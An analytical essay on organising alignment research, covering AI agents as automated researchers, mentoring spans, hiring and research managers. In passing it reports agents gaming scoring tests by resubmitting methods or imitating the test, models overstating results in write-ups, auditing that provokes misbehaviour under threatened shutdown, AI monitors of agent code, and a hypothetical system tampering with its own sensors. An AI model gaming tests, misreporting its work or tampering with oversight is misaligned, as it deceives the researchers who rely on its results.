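Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make the best case for AI agents as alignment researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and giving harmful help when a user disguises the request. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and posted the score for the others to see.

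The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods also did well on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Results from training against only one test did not carry over to others, so success depended heavily on the people who chose the tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave each up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working that long use about $130 of model time, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, excluding the computing power for training in both cases. The performance comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. But starting agents from a researcher's idea did not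 improve the agents' results. For this kind of problem, an experienced researcher's advice seems to add little once somebody has built the tests.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar result on a less routine question, whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. AI agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

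Choosing experiments is closer to an expert's job than running them. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tests how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, and a separate coding agent does all the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

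Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months. So the models have improved more in how fast they reach a good result than in their ability to find an excellent one. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, so the result is little evidence of how well models can choose between research proposals that nobody can score, which they did poorly in *TASTE*.

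Two other studies found clearer limits. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

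The agents in the second study had to satisfy expert judges, whereas Epoch AI's task had a numerical measure of success, and the models still fell far short. A good test therefore isn't enough when the solution requires a new method, at least for models of that generation. Both studies also describe a fast-moving field at one point in time. Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task but didn't fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so we can't tell from their results whether they could have invented it.

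### Which layer AI occupies

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI has moved well beyond routine work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may have rated Claude's work too highly, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

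*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June, describes three levels of work at the company. New staff carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced people are given a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude had reached the second level by then, but people were still better at choosing goals. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though again a Claude model judged the results.

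Garicano's model takes the problems as given, so it doesn't separate these levels. By its definitions, AI is now both a junior and an expert in much of AI research. It does the work first, and people stuck on a technical question often ask it before asking a colleague. One Anthropic employee regretted that small requests for help, such as getting a script to run, no longer bring colleagues together. People now mostly choose the problem, build the test and decide whether to trust the result, much like the architects' managers, who did most of their work before their teams began.

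Even an AI that is more capable than most people may not replace a team of them. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model workers with several skills. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer has the reverse, and the work needs both. They measure competence by the harmonic mean, which stays low if either skill is low. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 on both has a competence of 4, well above any one of these people but below the team. Copies of the same AI can't make up for one another's weaknesses.

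Imas and colleagues separate competence from coordination, the ability to work well with others. In their example, the best size for a firm is

1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1.

The best size for a firm is 6 at a coordination of 0.75, about 16 at 0.9, and unlimited at 1. Competence makes a firm more productive but doesn't change its best size. These numbers are invented, but the distinction between competence and coordination is useful because today's AI agents are much better at tasks than at working together. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. If agents learn to coordinate without losses, a very large organisation could have AI in nearly every layer. Until then, somebody has to divide the work among the agents and combine the results.

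### Human time as the limit

In Ide and Talamàs's model, human time is scarce, but better AI uses less of it, because abler agents refer fewer problems. With errors that only a person can catch, this changes. Suppose AI agents attempt every problem and solve a share z, and that an expert spends v on checking each of their answers. If h is again the helping cost, combining the two models gives a span of

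1 / (h × (1 − z) + v × z).

The table assumes that h is 0.5 and that checking an answer takes a tenth of the time an agent needs for a problem. To keep the comparison simple, it also assumes that agents recognise the problems they can't solve, but that the expert can't rely on this and so checks all their answers.

| Problems the AI agents solve | Agents per expert, no checking | Agents per expert, every answer checked |
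|---|---|---|
| 85% | 13 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 40 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 200 | 9.6 |

Without checking, the span grows without limit as AI gets better. With checking, it can never exceed 10.

Faster agents make the span smaller still. If they work twice as fast and checks take as long as before, a check takes a fifth as long as an agent spends on each problem, and the limit falls from 10 agents to 5. The expert checks as many answers as before, but it takes fewer agents to supply them. A researcher who works eight hours a day and takes half an hour to check a result can approve at most 16 a day, however many agents there are. Idle agents cost little, so the organisation should worry less about keeping them busy than about which 16 results the researcher sees.

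AI seems to have sped up some parts of research much more than others. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report describes its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. If AI had cut the time for some tasks to almost nothing and left the rest unchanged, the rest would have taken more than half of the original research time. Those remaining tasks probably include human review and waiting for experiments to run. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

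An organisation can save checking time by using scores to choose what people review. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study produced about 150 scored methods for each failure, but a researcher needs to study only the best few. This works as long as the scores reflect how good the methods are. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the test. Cheating raises scores, so a method that benefits from undetected cheating is more likely to be among the few a person reads.

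AI can also do the checking. In Chen and colleagues' study, one AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking before each run, and another compared it with the agent's written description. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads every proposed change to the code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website, all of which its engineers had missed. That makes it a useful addition to human review, though it would still have missed most of the bugs. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, much as experts who trained together make the same mistakes.

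Both methods are least useful for open-ended research, where there may be no score to rank results by and a reviewer has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the experiments. If the write-up overstates the results, as in Epoch AI's study, the reviewer can't rely on it and has to go back to the experiments. In Xu and colleagues' model, an organisation that has AI do the work and people check it gains only if checking, plus the expected time for redoing wrong answers, takes less time than doing the work by hand. A researcher who needs three days to verify a result that would have taken three days to produce by hand saves no time, even if the agent finished it in an hour.

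## Alignment research in the model's terms

No published work seems to apply Garicano's model to alignment research, so the application here is our own. The closest thing is Garicano's suggestion, in Epoch AI's *Not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, that agents could do the routine tasks in customer service and experts could handle the exceptions. That works in customer service because customers keep asking the same questions. Alignment researchers disagree about how much of their work is routine in this sense.

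### How much of the work consists of exceptions

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies the theory of agency, thinks the most important problems are ones nobody knows how to approach. "We don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems", he wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He therefore advised newcomers to work out for themselves what the key problems are, without committing to an established researcher's strategy.

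Three years later, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth called the hope that alignment would acquire a paradigm "basically dead", and blamed the way the field selects its researchers. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows even when nobody can check its answers. She learns why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. After many such cases, most researchers are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight because he can see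 there.

One reviewer of the essay replied that much of this is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Another liked the essay but thought people can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, argues in *What just happened* (2026) that most alignment research no longer even aims at new scientific concepts. He exempts agent foundations and parts of interpretability. In the comments, a critic objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin. He conceded that some subjects are messy, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Another commenter, who contributed to the early results in agent foundations, enjoys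 the subject but sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a field with much clearer targets. Researchers who want a weak model to supervise a strong one can measure how much of the gap between the two a method closes. Finished models are tested with an auditing agent, which puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and simple additions to the training data removed some kinds of misbehaviour almost completely. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise describes alignment as work that takes many rounds of experiments.

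Leike admits that all this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that nobody can score reliably, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. But he thinks this may not slow the field much, since decisions that depend on research taste take up very little of his team's time.

The time people spend on a problem is a poor guide to how much depends on it. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that researchers make small judgements all through their work, such as what to plot and which odd results to mention, so nobody can check those judgements separately. People also drop problems they can't solve, and dropped problems take no time. Suppose a group comes across 60 routine problems and 40 conceptual ones, and immediately gives up on 30 of the conceptual ones. Conceptual problems are then only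 10 of the 70 it works on, or 14%, although they were 40% of those it came across. Lists of published work have the same bias. Arb Research admits that its catalogue of AI safety research mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

Wentworth and Leike could therefore both be describing the field accurately. They disagree about whether people have to solve the dropped problems themselves. Leike argues that people need only build a model that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that the model can then work on the rest. Wentworth lists almost the same argument among the excuses people give for avoiding hard problems.

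Leike's plan has the advantage that it can start with work people know how to check. But it only postpones the need for better tests, because Leike himself classes automated alignment research as hard to score. Somebody still has to judge a trusted model's proposed solution to a conceptual problem, and experts disagree about far simpler questions, such as which of two experiments is worth running.

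### Different kinds of alignment work

Predictability and helping cost vary across kinds of alignment work, as they do across kinds of medicine. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the table gives rough judgements for five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Predictability | Learning cost | Helping cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests and training runs | High | Low | Low, because a colleague can run the code and see the fault |
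| Building safety measures into a company's products | Fairly high | High, often years of engineering experience | Moderate between people who know the company's systems |
| New experiments within an established agenda | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Mathematical theory within an agreed direction | Low | High | High |
| Looking for a new framework | Very low | Unknown | Very high, because the junior must explain the framework before the problem |

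According to Leike, Anthropic's Claude can already do most standard tests and training runs by itself, so less of the work in the top row is left for people. Product work is also hard to enter, because a safety measure has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and people outside the companies have no way to practise this.

Even the learning cost is unknown in the bottom row. Wentworth recommends a broad technical background but says nobody yet knows which combination of subjects is right. He also warns that anyone with a new framework will spend a lot of effort explaining it to funders and other researchers.

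If work becomes less predictable and nothing else changes, a hierarchy becomes more valuable relative to working alone. In alignment, however, the helping cost probably rises too. The next table puts illustrative numbers into Garicano's formulas.

| | λ/c | Helping cost | Span | Output per head | Output per head, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments within an established agenda | 10 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
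| Theory within an agreed direction | 4 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Looking for a new framework | 2.13 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

A hierarchy adds about as much value in theory as in experiments, though theory has less than half as many juniors per expert. It adds almost nothing to the search for a new framework, and even that estimate is too high, because the formulas are based on the assumption that somebody higher up eventually knows the answer. People looking for new frameworks may do better working independently or in pairs, as Wentworth's advice implies, while people running experiments have more to gain from joining a team.

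### Whom organisations hire

The best description of hiring in the field comes from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They told him that many talented juniors want to enter the field but organisations have too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money can't grow quickly, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and prefer candidates who have worked with a trusted colleague.

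Garicano's original model doesn't predict this, because it lets an organisation with unpredictable work train more experts. When experts are scarce, juniors who ask fewer questions are worth more. Suppose an independent junior produces 1 unit a week and needs one hour of a mentor's time, while a more brilliant junior produces 1.5 units but needs four hours. A mentor with ten hours a week can support ten independent juniors, who produce 10 units, or two and a half brilliant ones, who produce 3.75. The organisation should hire the independent juniors if it can afford ten salaries, and the brilliant ones if it can afford only two.

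So the hiring pattern fits a version of the model in which experts are slow to train, as they are in a new field. But organisations with many applicants can insist on people who need little help, which would also produce this pattern. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, mentions nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 fellowship places in its job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS have grown about 20-fold in three years.

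Some evidence suggests that supervision isn't the only limit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, although many take under 3% of applicants. The fellowships may think the remaining applicants would need too much help, or may be bad at recognising good ones. Teichman also heard from some large organisations that could supervise more people but couldn't get approval for new posts.

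A better test would be whether an organisation starts accepting juniors who need more help after it gains a senior researcher. It should if supervision is the limit, but not if it is selective only because it has so many applicants. Nobody seems to have collected the data.

MATS describes its findings as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". It chose the organisations itself, focused on technical work, and has an interest in the result, since it trains the juniors whom these organisations might hire. But people had complained about a shortage of supervisors before. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team expected a shortage of managers to limit its growth, according to a quotation in a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier MATS report.

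In a 2024 MATS report, yams, Jones and colleagues sort researchers into three roles. An "iterator" runs experiments and develops ideas within an existing agenda. A "connector" creates a new agenda or a whole new approach. An "amplifier" helps other people work better, for example by managing projects. They say an amplifier seldom generates research ideas but may serve as lieutenant to someone with better research taste.

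Garicano's juniors and experts are iterators, since they solve problems that somebody has already defined. The connector's job is closer to developing a replacement technology in *Organizing Growth*, because a new approach changes which problems people face. In late 2025, organisations mostly wanted iterators for technical research, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. MATS hasn't checked whether the forecasts in its 2024 report were accurate.

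The interviewees also said that senior engineers use AI tools much better than junior ones. A senior engineer notices when the AI has designed a program badly and tells it what to change. Juniors often accept the program as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. This fits the model by Xu and colleagues in which juniors who check AI's work need to know more than before. The observation dates from late 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since then. If they now produce fewer badly designed programs, seniors' advantage in engineering may have shrunk, though their advantage in deciding what an experiment shows has probably shrunk less.

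### How many juniors a mentor can support

A mentor's span is the hours the mentor has for juniors divided by the hours each junior needs. Fellowship programmes publish rough figures for the hours each junior needs. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* promises fellows, who work 40 hours a week, at least one hour a week with their mentor. Some may get less, since *What I like about MATS and research management*, written by a research manager, gives the default as 30 minutes. The research groups in MATS's *Summer 2026* programme have their own arrangements.

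| Arrangement | Mentor's meeting time | Fellows a mentor could meet in 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Default according to the research manager | 30 minutes for each fellow | 20 |
| AI control, which studies how to limit the harm an untrustworthy system can do | 1 hour for each fellow | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 1 hour for each fellow and a 2-hour group meeting | 8 |
| Theory at the Alignment Research Center | At least 1 hour for each fellow, and often 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 at the higher figures |

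Besides meeting with fellows, mentors answer messages, read drafts and think about what each fellow should try next. If every hour of meetings adds another hour of this work, a mentor with ten hours a week can support five fellows with one hour of meetings each, but only two or three with two hours each.

SPAR, another mentoring programme, expects its mentors to spend between two and ten hours a week on supervision. That is enough for one to five juniors if each needs two hours a week. If each needs four, a mentor with only two hours couldn't properly support even one.

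Actual groups are about this size or smaller. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes fellowship groups of one mentor and three or four juniors. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. This ratio probably understates how many fellows a typical mentor works with, since some projects have several mentors. Still, it suggests many mentors set aside only a few hours a week. Others do far more, such as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who has worked with about 60 fellows over the years. One way to take more fellows is therefore to persuade more mentors to give an extra hour or two, which would come out of their research time.

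In the example of Garicano's model where the span is 11.2, each junior takes up 9% of an expert's week, or about 3.6 hours out of 40. A junior who refers every problem, at a helping cost of 0.3, takes up 12 hours. MATS guarantees each fellow one hour a week with a mentor. Either the fellows need unusually little help, which is plausible given how they are selected, or they go without some of the help they could use. We can't tell which from meeting times, because these measure how much help mentors offer, not how much fellows want.

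The difference probably matters most in conceptual work. A fellow in agent foundations gets about as much individual time with a mentor as one who runs experiments, although the problems are much harder to explain. The fellow presumably has to do more of the thinking alone, and the agent foundations mentor looks for applicants with both philosophical and mathematical skill.

Weekly meetings also replace the queue with a timetable, so the mentor knows in advance how much time to set aside, and three fellows can't all ask for help at once. But a question that comes up at a random time waits three and a half days on average for the next meeting. Mentors answer simpler questions by message, usually within a day or two. An unfamiliar problem that takes three meetings to discuss would take about two and a half weeks, or a fifth of a twelve-week fellowship.

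### Five ways to make expert time go further

An organisation can increase a mentor's span by reducing the number of questions, the time each one takes, or both. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Remedy | Effect on routine questions | Effect on conceptual exceptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agendas and shared vocabulary | Fewer and shorter | Shorter, but about as many | Experts' writing time, and newcomers who question the agenda less |
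| Research managers | Fewer reach the mentor | Little change | Salaries, and good managers are scarce |
| Better training | Fewer | Little change for years | Trainers' time |
| Stricter selection | Fewer | Small, unless it finds people with unusual knowledge | Promising people whom the field turns away |
| Making vague problems measurable | Fewer, and quicker to check | Turns some of them into routine problems | Experts' time, and a risk of measuring the wrong thing |

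If a mentor writes down the reasons for an agenda, its terms and the approaches that have already failed, they don't need to explain them to every fellow. Suppose the writing takes 60 hours and saves half an hour per fellow each week. Over a twelve-week programme that saves six hours per fellow, so the mentor recovers the time after ten fellows, or two programmes with five fellows each. A mentor whose fellows work on conceptual problems might have two or three at a time and need four programmes, by which time the approach may have changed.

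Writing helps with conceptual problems because people can describe a problem faster once they share words for it. *Disagreements about alignment* recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind each framework, write clearer summaries, and organise attempts to find each framework's weaknesses. This should help juniors see which school's experts to ask. But clearer writing won't supply an answer that nobody has, and it is unlikely by itself to give a field a paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

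A clear agenda can also discourage people from asking whether it is the right one. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* points out that most fellowships expect a fellow to work on the mentor's agenda. A fellow who spends three weeks asking whether the whole approach makes sense may look like a bad fellow, and has no paper to show employers. Some mentors let their fellows work on roughly what they like, but a programme that relies on written agendas will tend to produce iterators, even though organisations expect to need more connectors.

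### Research managers as a middle layer

Research managers take over the parts of supervision that don't require an expert. At MATS they meet most fellows every week and help them plan their research, keep to their goals, settle conflicts and prepare for meetings with the mentor. In GovAI's advertisement, one manager has 10 to 15 fellows. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* mentions five groups per manager, with 15 to 20 juniors and five mentors in total. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* advertises a post one layer up, whose holder initially leads three or four research managers.

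A research manager usually knows less than the junior about the junior's research question and doesn't try to answer it. The manager is therefore not a middle layer in Garicano's sense, even though the organisation chart looks like a knowledge hierarchy. A cardiology fellow is a middle layer, because the fellow can answer most of the questions that residents can't. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people can be great research managers without being great researchers.

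The benefit therefore depends on what juniors would otherwise ask their mentors about. Suppose a fellow on an established agenda needs two hours of a mentor's time a week, half of it for planning and progress. If a research manager takes over that half, a mentor with ten hours a week can support ten fellows instead of five. A fellow on a conceptual problem might need four hours, with only half an hour for planning, so a research manager would raise the number of fellows the mentor can support from 2.5 to 2.9.

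A manager who works 40 hours a week with 15 fellows on established agendas would save the fellows' mentors 15 hours a week, so each hour saved takes 2.7 hours of the manager's time. With fellows doing conceptual research, it takes 5.3 hours. If experts are as scarce as the interviewees say, hiring a manager is clearly worthwhile in the first case. It might still be in the second, but most organisations probably have better uses for the money. These figures don't include the direct benefit to fellows of a manager's help, which may be considerable.

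Research managers are scarce too. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, considers them a bottleneck for the field, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found that organisations struggle to hire them. MATS employs many research managers, so Kidd is well informed but not neutral. An organisation could hire experienced managers from outside the field, since much of the job is not specific to alignment. An outsider would struggle to serve as a second expert, but a research manager doesn't need to be one.

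How the mentor uses the saved time also matters. If a mentor saves five hours a week and uses them to take on five more fellows with routine projects, the conceptual problems get no more attention than before.

### Training juniors or selecting them

Training works best for knowledge that many juniors need, because an expert can teach a whole class at once. A 20-hour course with 20 students takes one hour of expert time per student. If an expert instead spends 20 hours teaching one junior, and this saves the expert an hour of questions a week, it takes 20 weeks to recover the time. A twelve-week fellowship is too short for that, but the six- to twelve-month extensions that MATS offers are long enough, and about 80% of the fellows who apply for one get it.

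The organisations MATS interviewed want juniors who can find their way around a large codebase and work on it with other engineers. MATS suggests giving fellows access to one to practise on. It describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Fellows seem to learn it slowly from experienced researchers, if at all, so better courses will mostly reduce routine questions.

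Wentworth has tried to train people for conceptual work and concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study. He would rather recruit people who already have the knowledge and ability of a physics PhD graduate. His evidence is mostly his own experience of who makes progress, and one reviewer replied that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. But his argument and the model both imply that a short course can teach only what somebody already knows how to teach, and for conceptual problems nobody is sure what that is.

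Selecting fellows saves mentors time once the fellows arrive, but it also takes time. GovAI's programme receives about 200 applications for each place. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 17 hours per place, more than the 12 hours of meetings that MATS guarantees in a whole programme. Organisations therefore need to leave most of the reading to people who aren't mentors.

Organisations also can't select applicants very accurately. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best assessments correlate only moderately with job performance. Suppose one applicant in ten can work independently, and a test passes 80% of these people and 10% of the others. Out of 100 applicants, 8 independent people and 9 others pass, so fewer than half of those who pass can work independently.

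Longer observation should help, but some MATS interviewees thought even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let a programme assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Organisations also trust references from well-known researchers in the field, which makes it harder for outsiders to get in.

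Strict selection can benefit a single organisation a lot, but it benefits the field as a whole less. If one group hires the most independent juniors, other groups have to choose from the rest. The people every group turns away might have become experts after a year or two of help, and without them the shortage of supervisors will last longer.

*Industrializing a small field* (2026) proposes that funders look for established researchers in neighbouring fields and offer them money to change direction, instead of waiting for applications. For example, people who study how to verify agreements about AI use a framework that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed. The essay reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had asked the two to do more of this work. Recruiting such people would add experts directly, and they may bring ideas that nobody in alignment has. But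 they will need time to learn which of their methods apply. The approach looks most promising where a problem in alignment already resembles one from the other field, as with verification and cryptography.

### Turning vague problems into measurable ones

An expert can also spend time building a test that lets juniors see for themselves whether they have solved a problem. Researchers do this with "model organisms", AI models that misbehave in a known way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that the name comes from fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are easy to work with. A junior can try different methods of correcting such a model and see which ones succeed, without asking an expert each time.

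Suppose an expert takes 200 hours to build the test and an hour to judge an attempt without it. If the expert uses the test to pick out the best attempt in twenty and judges only that one, the test saves 57 minutes per attempt, and the expert recovers the time after about 210 attempts. Five juniors who each make one attempt a week would need most of a year to make that many, while AI agents can do it in a few days. Agents have therefore made measurable problems much more valuable.

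Of the five remedies, this is the only one that can turn a conceptual exception into a routine problem. But somebody still has to decide what the test should measure, and this is probably a job for the same few experts whose time the organisation wanted to save. Leike suggests that in areas without a good measure, researchers could write a scoring guide, let AI systems optimise against it, and improve it until it is hard to cheat. Each round would show the expert some of the guide's flaws, but it wouldn't reveal an error that raises the score if the expert also overlooks it.

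A test can also leave out what made the problem hard. Wentworth gives the example of a researcher, Carol, who wants to find out what an AI system knows. She notices that the system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and then nobody would see that anything was wrong. She has no idea how to deal with this, so she assumes the sensors are reliable and works on the easier problem that remains. Carol could build a good test for that easier problem, and juniors or AI agents might soon get perfect scores on it. The test would save her a lot of time, but she would know no more about a system that tampers with its sensors.

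Carol's simplification could still be reasonable as a first step, since methods that fail even with reliable sensors are unlikely to work without them. But she should record her assumption alongside the test results, or the next junior may think the perfect scores mean the problem is solved.
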